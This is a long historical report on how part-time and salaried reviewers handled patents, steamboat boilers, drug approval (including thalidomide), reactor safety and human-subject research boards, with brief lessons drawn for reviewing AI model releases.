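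Thornton's career is some evidence that one technically trained person could do much of the work that had overwhelmed the board. He read the applications and formed a view on whether the inventions were new, and he issued far more patents than the board had. He also published a guide for applicants and began letting inventors correct faulty patents, a practice that Congress later wrote into law.

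But Thornton was a poor judge of patents in one important field, steamboats, because he had invested in Fitch's steamboat company and considered himself an inventor of the technology. In 1811 he protested that a patent held by Robert Fulton, the successful steamboat builder, was not new. He also refused for years to give the public copies of patents without the owner's permission, despite an 1809 order from the Attorney General. He gave way only after his dispute with the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted technology, reached President John Quincy Adams.

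Thornton's successors did the same job very differently. Thomas Jones, a former chemistry professor, read the applications and advised people to withdraw the hopeless ones. John Craig, a former headmaster, refused to read them because he thought the law didn't let him act on what he found. He therefore missed cases where two people claimed the same invention, and the office issued even more invalid patents. James Pickett, a former diplomat with no technical background, reportedly relied on a long-serving employee, Charles Keller, to spot inventions that weren't new.

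In 1835 the Patent Office issued 737 patents, bringing the American total to about 10,000. The next year a Senate committee under John Ruggles of Maine reported on the results, and Lawrence Kingsland quotes its complaints in *The United States Patent Office*. Many patents were void because they overlapped with one another or claimed things already in use, and the courts were filling with lawsuits. Some people copied a machine in the office's model room, changed a detail, and applied for their own patent in the next room. They then sold the rights, county by county, to buyers who couldn't check them. The committee estimated that buyers spent several hundred thousand dollars a year on void patents.

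Ruggles had a personal interest, since he hoped to patent his own invention and later received the first patent under the new law. But his account fits complaints Thornton had been making for decades.

### Salaried examiners from 1836

Congress's *Patent Act of 1836* set up a Patent Office with a commissioner and a staff of seven, only one of whom was an "examining clerk", paid $1,500 a year. Application fees covered all salaries. Staff could not acquire any interest in a patent while they worked there, except by inheritance.

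The examination now followed a set procedure. If an invention was not new, the commissioner had to tell the applicant why and point to the earlier work. The applicant could narrow the claim, or withdraw it and get back $20 of the $30 fee. An applicant who still disagreed could pay $25 to appeal to three disinterested people, including, if practicable, at least one who knew the field. Each of the three earned up to $10 per case. According to Kingsland, Congress replaced them with a judge three years later.

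Keller became the first examiner. He was a self-taught machinist, but he had years of experience with patents and had helped shape the reform. Within four months the first commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, suggested that he needed a second examiner. Ruggles thought the job called for "extensive scientific attainments" and a grasp of the 10,000 American patents and another 30,000 in Europe. Later recruits came closer to this standard. Henry Renwick, for example, had trained as an engineer at Columbia College, and other candidates collected references from the country's leading scientists. There were only a handful of examiners in the 1850s, but by 1870 Congress had authorised almost 70 examining posts.

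The change quickly reduced the number of patents issued, from 737 in 1835 to 435 in 1837. Ellsworth estimated that the share of applications granted had dropped from nearly all to about 66 percent. Together, the 1837 figures imply roughly 660 applications that year. Even if three examiners shared them, each would have handled about four times as many as the whole cabinet board had received in a year.

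A lower grant rate alone does not show that the examiners refused the right applications, but there is a little evidence that they did. Inventors began to sell their patents more often, which suggests that buyers had become more confident that a patent was worth having.

Applicants then complained that the examiners were too strict. Munn & Co., the largest patent agency, used its magazine, *Scientific American*, to campaign against "scientific men" who refused inventions that a practical mechanic would have accepted. The agency compared individual examiners' grant rates to show that the outcome depended on who read the application.

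Full-time salaries gave the examiners time to do the work but didn't protect them from the politicians who controlled hiring. In the 1850s Robert McClelland, the Secretary of the Interior, wanted to give the examiners' jobs to his party's supporters, and Commissioner Charles Mason resigned twice over his interference. After Mason left for good in 1857, his successor dismissed most of the examiners and hired less scientific ones, and the office began granting a larger share of applications.

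### Were busy officials to blame?

Kingsland, himself a Commissioner of Patents, gives the usual account of the board, in which its members had more pressing business, so applications waited and Congress had to relieve them. Jefferson's letter to Williamson is good evidence for this. He had reason to exaggerate, because he was asking to be rid of the work and was never a wholehearted supporter of patents. In 1813 he was still arguing that countries without them produced just as many useful inventions. But he also admitted that he had given uninformed opinions, which did him no credit, and his other papers show the demands on his time.

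The small number of patents is much weaker evidence of failure. The board granted about 57 in all, and it received at least 114 applications in 1790 and 1791 alone. Walterscheid cites a count showing that 49 of those 114 applications, or 43 percent, led to patents. Modern grant rates have ranged from 40 to 70 percent, so the board's rate doesn't by itself show that its members lacked time to read applications.

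Swanson suggests that many of the patents were missing for reasons other than the board's severity. Some inventors may have dropped their applications when the board asked for models or a trip to Philadelphia. Similarly, most of those who had petitioned Congress for patents before 1790 evidently never applied to the board. Other inventions may have been old or may not have worked. In 1804 Thornton told John Quincy Adams that almost none of the applications he saw were new.

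One example of a failed invention is the method Jacob Isaacks of Rhode Island claimed to have found for making sea water drinkable. Jefferson tested it in March 1791 with a group of Philadelphia scientists and found it no better than ordinary distillation. Isaacks was asking Congress for a reward, not the board for a patent, but there is no reason to think that patent applicants were more reliable. The new law of 1793 let inventors carry over cases still before the board, so some of their applications were pending rather than failed.

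Swanson calls this evidence "hints" because so few records survive. The true grant rate could have been lower than 43 percent, because the list of 114 leaves out applications that the board had already refused. But we couldn't tell from even a very low rate whether the board was overworked, strict or right to refuse them.

Another possible cause is the phrase "sufficiently useful and important". The Act didn't define it, and importance is hard to predict. The first patent went to Samuel Hopkins for a way of making potash, an industrial chemical. Leading scientists supported the method, but Hopkins could not make money from it. Swanson thinks the board may have given up on judging importance and settled for asking whether an invention was new and seemed to work.

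Congress used the same phrase again in 1836 and the examiners managed, so it is hard to blame the phrase for the board's difficulties. The examiners also had to check whether anyone had already invented, patented or described the invention, and whether the applicant had already been selling it. A vague standard seems to have done little harm when the law also gave reviewers specific facts to check. The lack of a rule on rival inventors did more damage, because the board had no accepted way to decide between their claims.

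The lack of an appeal explains even less about the delays, since appeals would have given the board more work. The best-documented grievance, over steamboats, came from men who had all received patents. Ruggles thought that examiners with the power to refuse needed someone to check them, and an appeal may have made refusals easier to accept. But applicants kept complaining about unfair refusals after they gained a right of appeal in 1836.

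Overwork is therefore the best explanation for why Congress abolished the board, but it only partly explains what the board did badly. Nor does the board's failure show that senior officials can never review anything. Jefferson was trying to test, judge and decide by himself, and Congress never tried giving the board an examiner to do the testing and judging. Instead, it dropped examination for 43 years. There were full-time staff from 1802 onwards, but they couldn't stop bad patents either, because they had no authority to refuse them.

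### How a patent differs from a safety decision

To decide whether an invention is new, examiners can search earlier patents and books, and stop once they find the same machine. Someone reviewing an AI model or a drug has to predict what will happen when people use it, and may need to run experiments first. The examiners of 1837 could get through hundreds of cases a year partly because so much of their evidence already existed. Judging an invention's importance was the closest the patent board's work came to prediction, and the board may have avoided it.

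Mistakes are also easier to correct with patents than with model releases. A worthless patent can make people pay licence fees and spend years in court, but a judge can cancel it, and the inventor's rivals have good reason to request that. People put at risk by a dangerous model may not know about it until it has harmed them. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no court can recall every copy. Leaving the courts to deal with bad decisions worked poorly for patents between 1793 and 1836, and would work worse for model releases.

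Delay also does different harm in patent review than in model review. Inventors waiting for Jefferson's decision could still sell their machines, though someone might copy them, whereas a hold on a model's release keeps it off the market.

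## How did early safety regulators manage with few or part-time inspectors?

In 1838, Congress created its first safety inspections, for steamboats, and left them to part-time inspectors paid by the boat owners, although it had given the Patent Office a salaried examiner two years earlier. Boilers kept exploding, and Congress had to rewrite the law in 1852. A century later, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had about a dozen doctors reviewing new drugs, some of them half-time, and the law let a drug onto the market if they missed a deadline. Part-time work caused some of the problems in both cases, but the rules on pay, testing and deadlines caused more.

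### Five dollars an inspection

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes an estimate that steamboat boiler explosions killed some 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress had passed a law by July.

Congress's *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboat owners to ask a federal district judge to appoint one or more inspectors. Inspectors had to be "skilled and competent" and have no stake in making steam engines or boilers, but the Act set no test of their skill. They examined the hull once a year and the boilers every six months. The owner paid each inspector $5 per inspection, and the government paid them no salary.

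The inspector then wrote a certificate with an opinion on whether the boat was seaworthy or the boilers "sound and fit for use". The owner took it to the customs officer who issued licences, and faced a $500 penalty for running without a licence. The Act didn't define a sound boiler or prescribe a way to test one. An inspector could write that a boiler was unfit but couldn't order repairs, and nothing prevented the owner from asking another inspector.

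Congress also relied on the threat of punishment. A captain or engineer whose negligence killed someone could get ten years for manslaughter, and in a lawsuit the explosion counted as evidence that the owner had been negligent. But juries disliked convicting people of manslaughter for carelessness. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the Act's first ten years, according to Mashaw's legal history *Administration and “The Democracy”* (2008). Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted later had all or part of the penalty cancelled.

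In December 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported to the Senate on why boilers were still exploding. Customs officers and others had told him that the judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. The Act assumed that one person could inspect both hulls and steam engines, but almost nobody understood both. A captain with a bad boiler could therefore pick an inspector who knew hulls but not boilers. Boats also travelled long distances, so captains could look for the most lenient inspector in several districts, and inspectors competed for the fees.

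The fee did harm because the captain chose the inspector. An inspector earned $5 whether the boiler passed or failed, but one known for failing boilers would soon have had no customers. Burke's informants thought the inspections had become little more than a useless tax.

Paying inspectors more might not have helped much if their methods had stayed the same. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection "essentially useless" without a pressure test. An unsuccessful bill in 1832 would have required a pressure test every three months, but Congress left these tests out of the 1838 Act.

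### Salaries, specialists and a pressure test

Congress replaced this system for most passenger steamers with the Steamboat Act of 1852. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, with the Senate's consent, for their knowledge and experience of steam navigation. Each earned $1,500 a year plus travel costs, the same salary as the first patent examiner. Below them, each of 25 ports had two local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, so nobody had to be an expert in both. The district judge, the customs collector and the supervising inspector chose the local inspectors together, subject to the Treasury Secretary's approval.

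The early supervising inspectors mostly came from the steamboat business, since few other people had the knowledge. One was a captain who had inspected hulls for insurers. Another, William Burnett, had been acquitted of manslaughter after 15 passengers drowned while the steamboat *Swallow* was racing on the Hudson. The Act dealt with conflicts of interest case by case, voiding an inspection if the inspector or a business associate had an interest in the boat.

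Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspections, depending on the size of the boat, but the money now went to the Treasury. Inspectors received a fixed salary and lost their posts if they took any other fee. Charging companies for a review therefore needn't corrupt it, as long as the companies can't choose their reviewers and the reviewers' pay doesn't depend on pleasing them.

Many of the new inspectors were probably still part-time. Local inspectors earned $2,000 a year in New York and New Orleans but only $200 in Vermont, and in 12 of the 25 districts they earned $500 or less. Mashaw notes that the Act didn't require inspectors to give the job their full attention, and thinks Congress probably didn't expect them to. In 1853 the supervising inspectors complained that some local salaries were too low to attract or keep competent people. Congress had doubled the supervising inspectors'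 own pay to $3,000 by the time of *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a collection of the steamboat laws.

The average workload was modest. In 1856 the inspectors examined 1,122 steamers and licensed about 5,500 pilots and engineers. Each pair of inspectors would have handled roughly one boat and four licences a week if the work had been spread evenly over the original 25 ports. Two people in a quiet port could have done this alongside other work. The inspectors in New York or New Orleans would have had far more to do, and Congress paid them more for it.

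The Act also gave inspectors a proper test. They filled the boiler with cold water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. A new high-pressure boiler of standard size, made of good quarter-inch iron plate, had to withstand 165 pounds per square inch before it could run at 110. Manufacturers had to stamp the plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Inspectors could also have one of the safety valves locked so that the crew couldn't tamper with it.

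Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give their reasons in writing, and the owner could ask the supervising inspector to examine the case again. No other pair of inspectors could look at the boat until the owner fixed the fault. This stopped owners from searching for a lenient inspector, which the 1838 Act had allowed.

Engineers and pilots now also needed a licence, which they had to renew every year. The local inspectors judged their character, knowledge and experience, and could suspend or revoke a licence for negligence. In March 1853 the Baltimore Sun reported what it took to be the first such case. Two steamers had collided in fog on the Ohio River, and the Cincinnati inspectors suspended the pilots for not ringing their bells and blowing their whistles at least every two minutes.

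That fog rule came from the nine supervising inspectors, who met as a board to write national rules. By November 2, 1852, two months before the Act's main provisions took effect anywhere, they had approved certificate forms and the first rules for pilots and inspections. They later banned inflatable life preservers and arranged tests that showed supposedly fire-retardant paints didn't work. A poorly paid inspector in a small port didn't have to settle such questions alone, because more experienced people already had. A release review body could similarly have a few specialists set the tests and thresholds that less specialised staff apply.

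### Did the inspectors save lives?

The Treasury's annual report for 1857 put deaths on the Mississippi and its tributaries at 1,571 in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it. These figures probably overstate the drop, because the earlier one came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier figure is also twice the true number, deaths still fell by about 60 percent, while the number of passengers was growing.

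Langlois and colleagues used corrected data on boiler explosions and allowed for the growth in traffic. The table gives averages of their yearly rates for the five years before and after each Act. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first Act | 2.3 | 22 |
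| 1839–43, after the first Act | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1848–52, before the second Act | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1853–57, after the second Act | 0.2 | 2 |

Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 Act and a large one from the 1852 Act once they allowed for an existing decline in explosions per mile. The averages above make both Acts look successful because they don't account for this decline. It began in the 1820s as builders and crews learned from experience, and by about 1850 new pumps could keep water in the boilers while a boat stood at a dock, which is where most explosions happened.

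They also estimated what the explosion rate would have been if the old trend had continued. In 1853 the actual rate was less than a quarter of the projected one, but by 1860 it was more than half. The Act seems to have brought forward an improvement that was already under way, which saved lives in the meantime.

The staffing's contribution to this is harder to judge. Langlois and colleagues credit the pressure tests in particular, but their statistical model only compares the years before and after the Act, so it can't separate the effect of the tests from that of the salaries or the licences. They also suggest that federal research on boilers may have mattered more than either law. The government had paid for experiments in the 1830s and printed 10,000 copies of Burke's report summarising them.

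Mashaw credits the whole system, including an active agency that learned as it went, although a writer in the Claremont Review of Books doubts this account. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the same Act as changing the engineers, the safety devices and the bureaucracy together, so historians can't easily isolate one cause.

The pressure test and the fixed salary probably each needed the other to be effective. An inspector seeking fees could have skipped the test or ignored the result, and a salaried inspector without the test would have had to guess. Full-time work looks less important, because explosions fell sharply even though many inspectors had salaries too small to live on.

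### Sixty days to object to a drug

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 put the burden of proof on companies, which had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The agency then had 60 days to object. If it did nothing, the application took effect by default and the company could start selling.

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who became an FDA reviewer in August 1960, described in an oral history for the FDA how reviewers handled incomplete applications. They could write to the company that its application was incomplete and list what was missing, which kept the drug off the market. On the 59th day, someone checked that a letter had gone out for any application that raised concerns.

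Kelsey remembered 12 or 13 medical officers reviewing new drugs, "a number" of them half-time. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives seven full-time and four part-time reviewers, and the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported about a dozen. If the part-timers each worked half a week, WETA's figures are the equivalent of nine full-time doctors for the whole country's new drugs. Chemists and pharmacologists also read the applications, but they belonged to other parts of the agency, and the pharmacologists worked in another building.

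The part-timers were often young doctors who had just finished their hospital training. They gave the FDA half a day while they built up a practice in town. The government paid much less than medical practice did, and many doctors disliked desk work. Others left for the drug companies, which wanted the same skills.

Kelsey couldn't recall how many applications arrived each year, but she wasn't overwhelmed at first. Applications were shorter then. The one for thalidomide filled four volumes, each about as thick as a big-city phone book, whereas by the time of the interview an application could run to 150 or 200 volumes.

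Weak reviewing was probably more common than missed deadlines. Kelsey had heard of only one drug that got through because somebody forgot the deadline, but WETA reports that reviewers often approved applications even when the tests behind them were careless. Rejecting an application took more work than approving it, because the reviewer had to write a letter with specific objections and then read the company's reply. Reviewers at a short-staffed agency would have been tempted to approve applications just to avoid that work.

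### How Kelsey held up thalidomide

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the file because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

All three reviewers found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of German documents. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might be the only reason large doses hadn't harmed them. Kelsey thought that many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports read more like testimonials than scientific studies.

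On November 10, 1960, just before the deadline, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. This gave the reviewers 60 more days, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Merrell sent more material, but the reviewers found more gaps, and the company had to resubmit the application.

Early in 1961, Kelsey came across a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. The issue was a month old because of a mail delay. The FDA immediately asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, went to Europe and came back saying the nerve damage wasn't serious and might be due to poor diet. Kelsey wanted documents to support this, and asked the company to check with every American doctor who had used the drug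 on patients for several months.

In April Merrell also argued that people couldn't kill themselves with thalidomide as they could with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills. Kelsey agreed that this was partly true but didn't think it outweighed the unknown risks. On May 25 she wrote to Murray that Merrell seemed to have known about the nerve damage without disclosing it "forthrightly". Murray thought the letter slightly libellous.

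The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, since a drug that could harm an adult within a few months might harm a fetus over nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in women late in pregnancy. It wouldn't do a longer study, but it offered to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 the company brought its medical investigators to a meeting with the FDA. Some of them thought the agency was being obstructive, but they stopped criticizing it when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

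On November 30, 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. By then, Kelsey and her colleagues had kept the drug off the American market for almost 15 months, more than seven of the law's 60-day periods. Merrell formally withdrew its application on March 8, 1962.

The company's staff kept telephoning and visiting during those months, and they said openly that they wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, their best season for sedatives. Kelsey regarded such pressure as part of the job and understood why a company would be impatient after so much work. But she warned her superiors in a memo that a reviewer under this much pressure might find it expedient to give in. She later thought an experienced bureaucrat wouldn't have written that memo.

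Kelsey objected that Merrell had no evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and the law let her ask for it. She hadn't predicted that babies would be born without arms or legs. A reviewer who had to prove that the drug was dangerous would have had very little evidence before November 1961. For an AI review with a fixed time limit, the power to stop the clock when a developer's evidence is incomplete could therefore matter more than a few extra days.

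### Was it all down to one reviewer?

Kelsey reasonably called the review a team effort. Geismar and Oyama had their own objections, any one of the three reviewers could hold the application, and Kelsey's superior Ralph Smith joined her in a meeting with Murray about the nerve damage. The FDA's short official account, however, describes Kelsey as the one who refused to approve the drug despite constant pressure.

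The outcome still depended a good deal on who got the file. The letters went out under the medical officer's signature, and Murray had good relations with other people at the agency. Kelsey had studied the effects of quinine on embryos, so she was more likely than most doctors to ask about pregnancy, but her supervisors hadn't chosen her for that reason. If they had given the file to a half-time reviewer who also saw patients, that doctor might have accepted Merrell's second or third submission, though there is no way to be sure.

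Delaying the sale also failed to keep the drug from patients. The FDA believed that 30 or 40 doctors were testing thalidomide. After the withdrawal, it learned that Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors and told some that approval was near and they needn't bother much with records. FDA staff had to visit these doctors to collect the remaining supplies. They traced about 17 American children with thalidomide injuries, roughly half of whose mothers had got the drug overseas. The true number may have been higher, since some doctors kept no proper records and nobody counted miscarriages.

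A review body that only controls the public release of an AI model would likewise miss any use before release. The developer may already have given the model to its own staff and selected customers, so reviewers need to know who has it and on what terms.

### More work after 1962

Senators had been arguing about drug reform for five or six years. When news spread of how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments almost at once, and unanimously. The law, signed in October 1962, gave the FDA 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing. If the agency missed that deadline, the company could no longer sell the drug by default and had to keep waiting for approval. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, not just that it was safe.

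Companies now had to send the FDA chemical data, animal results and a plan for the trial before testing a drug on people. Kelsey became head of a new branch whose 12 or 13 physicians only reviewed these plans. That was as many doctors as the whole medical reviewing group had in 1960. A separate branch handled applications to sell drugs. Kelsey's branch began with 200 or 300 plans, because drugs already being tested needed one too, and by the mid-1970s the FDA was receiving between 600 and 900 a year.

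The new branch was soon short of staff. Companies could still hand out experimental drugs more widely than anyone could monitor, as happened with a solvent called DMSO. It was also not always clear which branch was responsible for a drug that a company had applied to sell but was still testing. After another inquiry, the FDA reorganised its reviewers around 1965 into six divisions, each covering certain kinds of drug. A doctor, a chemist and a pharmacologist in the same division now followed a drug from its first human tests to the decision on whether it could be sold.

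Checking whether researchers were telling the truth required more people. In the early 1960s FDA staff had found doctors falsifying results, but this work lapsed after the reorganisation because no division was responsible for it. In 1967 the agency set up a separate unit under Kelsey. The unit started with three professionals and a secretary to run five inspection programmes, and field inspectors helped with the visits. When the FDA decided that local committees should review the ethics of drug trials, it didn't have the staff to approve each committee, so it published rules for them to follow.

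Once drugs were no longer approved by default, a shortage of reviewers delayed safe drugs instead of letting unsafe ones through. This gave companies a strong interest in the FDA having enough reviewers, and 30 years later they agreed to pay fees so it could hire more.

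## When do part-time expert members work well?

In 1960, the FDA's half-time doctors did the same work as its full-time doctors but had less time for it. For most part-time experts who advise the American government today, full-time staff study a reactor or drug first, and the experts then look for weaknesses in what the staff have written. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the FDA's advisory committees have worked this way for decades. Institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, often have little staff help, and in the 1990s the boards at some large medical centres had less than two minutes for each agenda item. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed gene experiments while they were new, and lost most of its work as they became routine.

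### A committee for imagining accidents

In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned every American reactor at the time, asked a group of outside scientists to advise it on reactor safety. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the group, called the Reactor Safeguard Committee, for six years.

The members had few past accidents to learn from, and couldn't wait for more because a bad one might endanger a whole city. They asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show how safety equipment would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and judged the designer's analysis inadequate if they succeeded. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, an engineer on the committee thought that safeguards should come from experience instead of theory. He resigned after the first meeting, citing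 the pressure of other duties.

From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required a long report on the hazards of each planned reactor and its site. AEC staff read it first. If neither the report nor the staff's comments contained anything unusual, the part-time members gave their verdict without meeting. They called in the staff and the designers only for major problems or new types of reactor. The members also didn't have to weigh a reactor's dangers against its value to the atomic programme, because the commissioners kept that job for themselves.

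In 1953 the AEC merged the group with a second committee, on reactor sites, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to NRC's *ACRS History*. The workload grew quickly. The original committee had met 20 times in six years, but the new one held seven full meetings between spring 1954 and April 1955, plus smaller meetings on particular reactors. All the members had other jobs, so the AEC hired full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards.

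### The dispute over the Fermi reactor

The new staff and the committee soon disagreed. A group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, and name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The reactor would be far larger than the AEC's experimental breeder in Idaho, where part of the core had melted during a test in November 1955.

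On June 6, 1956, after more than a year of meetings with the designers, the committee wrote to the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. It asked for more experiments and doubted that they would be finished before the companies wanted to start the reactor. The letter was unanimous, even though Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on the project, was about 95 percent confident that the proposed experiments would give the necessary assurance and some of his colleagues were only 50 percent confident.

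The AEC's staff agreed that evidence was missing but thought the companies could gather it during construction. On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one to grant a construction permit, on condition that the companies solve the safety problems before receiving an operating licence. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had already told a House subcommittee in June that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8.

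Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted no, had read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee. The AEC then refused to give the full letter to Michigan's governor. It sent a copy to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but asked him to keep it confidential. His staff sent it back.

The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told the other members that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to further research. People often describe the case instead as an agency overriding its experts. The committee's letter was mostly about whether the reactor could operate safely, and the permit only allowed the companies to build it. But regulators find it harder to refuse a licence once a company has spent millions on a finished reactor, so by granting the permit the AEC had given up some of its power to act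 on the committee's doubts.

Brooks had also warned that new technologies produce surprises, often over details that seem trivial. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Fermi reactor and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

### The 1957 law

Anderson responded with a bill that made the committee permanent. Congress passed it in 1957 as part of the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear accident insurance law that the AEC badly wanted. The committee now had to review every application for a power or test reactor, and the AEC had to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on each case.

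The AEC had objected that members would be less frank in public and that the extra cases would overload them. When McCullough telephoned the members in late 1956, they agreed to let Congress see the reports it had asked for, but most didn't want releasing reports to become routine.

The fear about frankness seems to have been exaggerated. Former NRC chairman Richard Meserve, in an article from the American Nuclear Society, credits the committee with a lasting willingness to give candid and unpopular views. The worry about workload was more justified. In 1960, the Yankee Atomic company made several minor changes to its reactor after the committee had approved it. AEC staff testified that the changes didn't affect safety, but the hearing official still waited 45 days for the committee to review them. By 1961, the AEC was asking Congress to stop requiring the committee to review every reactor.

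### The reactor committee today

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms and choose their own chairman. The government pays them for each day they work, according to the statute (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2039*). They advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's safety work in 1975, but they can't block a licence.

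The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has a permanent office. One branch handles appointments, travel and pay, and another schedules topics and keeps in touch with the engineers reviewing each reactor (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*). This lets the members spend their limited days on the engineering. The committee also sets its meeting dates in advance, and the NRC (2026) announced the year's schedule in early January.

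In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes the resulting rule, which takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. Under the rule, the NRC will no longer have to send the committee licence renewal applications, and the committee will end its three-yearly reviews of the agency's safety research. The rule also sets a minimum of seven members, two fewer than have served over the past year.

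It makes sense for part-time members to concentrate on new designs, and the committee worked much this way in the early 1950s. Cutting members is riskier. Edwin Lyman, a physicist and critic of the nuclear industry, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had added members because companies were proposing unfamiliar designs. The savings are also small, at less than $400,000 a year by the NRC's estimate.

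### How the FDA uses outside advisers

The FDA has committees of outside advisers for different kinds of drugs and devices. Most members are doctors and scientists at universities and hospitals. They serve as "special government employees", a status for people an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days a year.

Federal ethics law bars part-time members of FDA advisory committees from working on matters that affect their own finances. The FDA can waive the rule when its need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict, and it publishes the waivers. In 2012 Congress removed a cap on the number of waivers the agency could grant. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared members' financial interests with their votes on drugs. Members with ties only to the company under review tended to vote in its favour, but those who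 also had ties to its competitors did not. A rule against all ties to industry would therefore exclude some people who show no sign of bias.

FDA reviewers spend months on an application before the committee meets. They write up their findings and set the questions for the members, and the company submits its own account. The members read both accounts, then question both sides and hear from the public, usually in a single day. They often vote, but the FDA makes the decision.

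*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's decisions. The meetings included 271 about approving a new product, 78 about a new use for an existing one, and 27 about safety. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22 percent of cases, or about 83. In three-quarters of those it was stricter than the committee, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. How often the FDA departed from the advice varied with how much the members agreed and with the type of decision.

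A newer study by Daval and colleagues, summarised in RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*, found that the FDA followed 262 of 298 committee votes, or 88 percent. It approved 142 of the 147 new products that committees had supported, so it was rarely stricter than the committees on those products, whereas Zhang and colleagues found more strictness. The studies cover different years and may also treat delayed approvals differently, since a company can win approval after an initial refusal by sending more evidence.

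The FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisers doesn't prove that they have much influence. The advisers see the same evidence as the staff, who also choose the questions, so the two groups might often have agreed even without any influence. The FDA also usually decides whether to consult the advisers. It held 50 advisory meetings on human drugs in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021.

The public vote can still make a decision harder to defend. In November 2020, FDA advisers almost unanimously rejected the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The agency approved it the following June, and three of the advisers resigned. Because the vote was public, people could see that the agency had gone against its own experts.

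### Ninety-one items in one meeting

Institutional review boards have more power than either of these committees, because researchers generally can't start a federally funded or FDA-regulated study on people without a board's approval. Congress and federal agencies began requiring them in the 1970s after a series of abuses by medical researchers. A board needs at least five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other connection to the institution. Most of the others typically work there and review studies on top of their usual jobs.

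In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* concluded that the boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". The inspectors spoke to representatives of about 75 boards and visited six large medical research centres, where the number of new studies had risen by an average of 42 percent in five years. Staffing at many boards had not kept up.

The most recent meetings at those centres typically lasted about two and a half hours. Members had to deal with an average of 18 new studies, 9 studies under a faster procedure, 43 changes to existing studies and 21 reports of harm to patients. That is 91 items, or about 100 seconds each. Even if they had spent the whole meeting on the 18 new studies, each would have had about eight minutes.

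Many boards coped by asking one or two members to read each study and summarise it for the rest. If those members had no concerns, the board might discuss the study only briefly or not at all. Studies already under way got even less attention. One member told the inspectors that he looked through the yearly reports during the meeting to see if a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if none had.

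Many boards also lacked people who understood newer fields such as genetic testing. They could hire consultants, but this cost money and slowed reviews. Training didn't supply the missing expertise. In a 1995 survey of 172 university boards, a quarter gave new members no training, and most of the others gave less than four hours.

The inspectors did not audit individual boards and said they had no evidence of widespread harm to patients. They showed that the boards had too little time to do the job properly, but they did not show how often this led boards to approve a dangerous study. Nearly two years later, few of the recommended reforms had happened, according to CancerNetwork's *Inspector General Office Report Finds Little Progress in IRB System Reform*.

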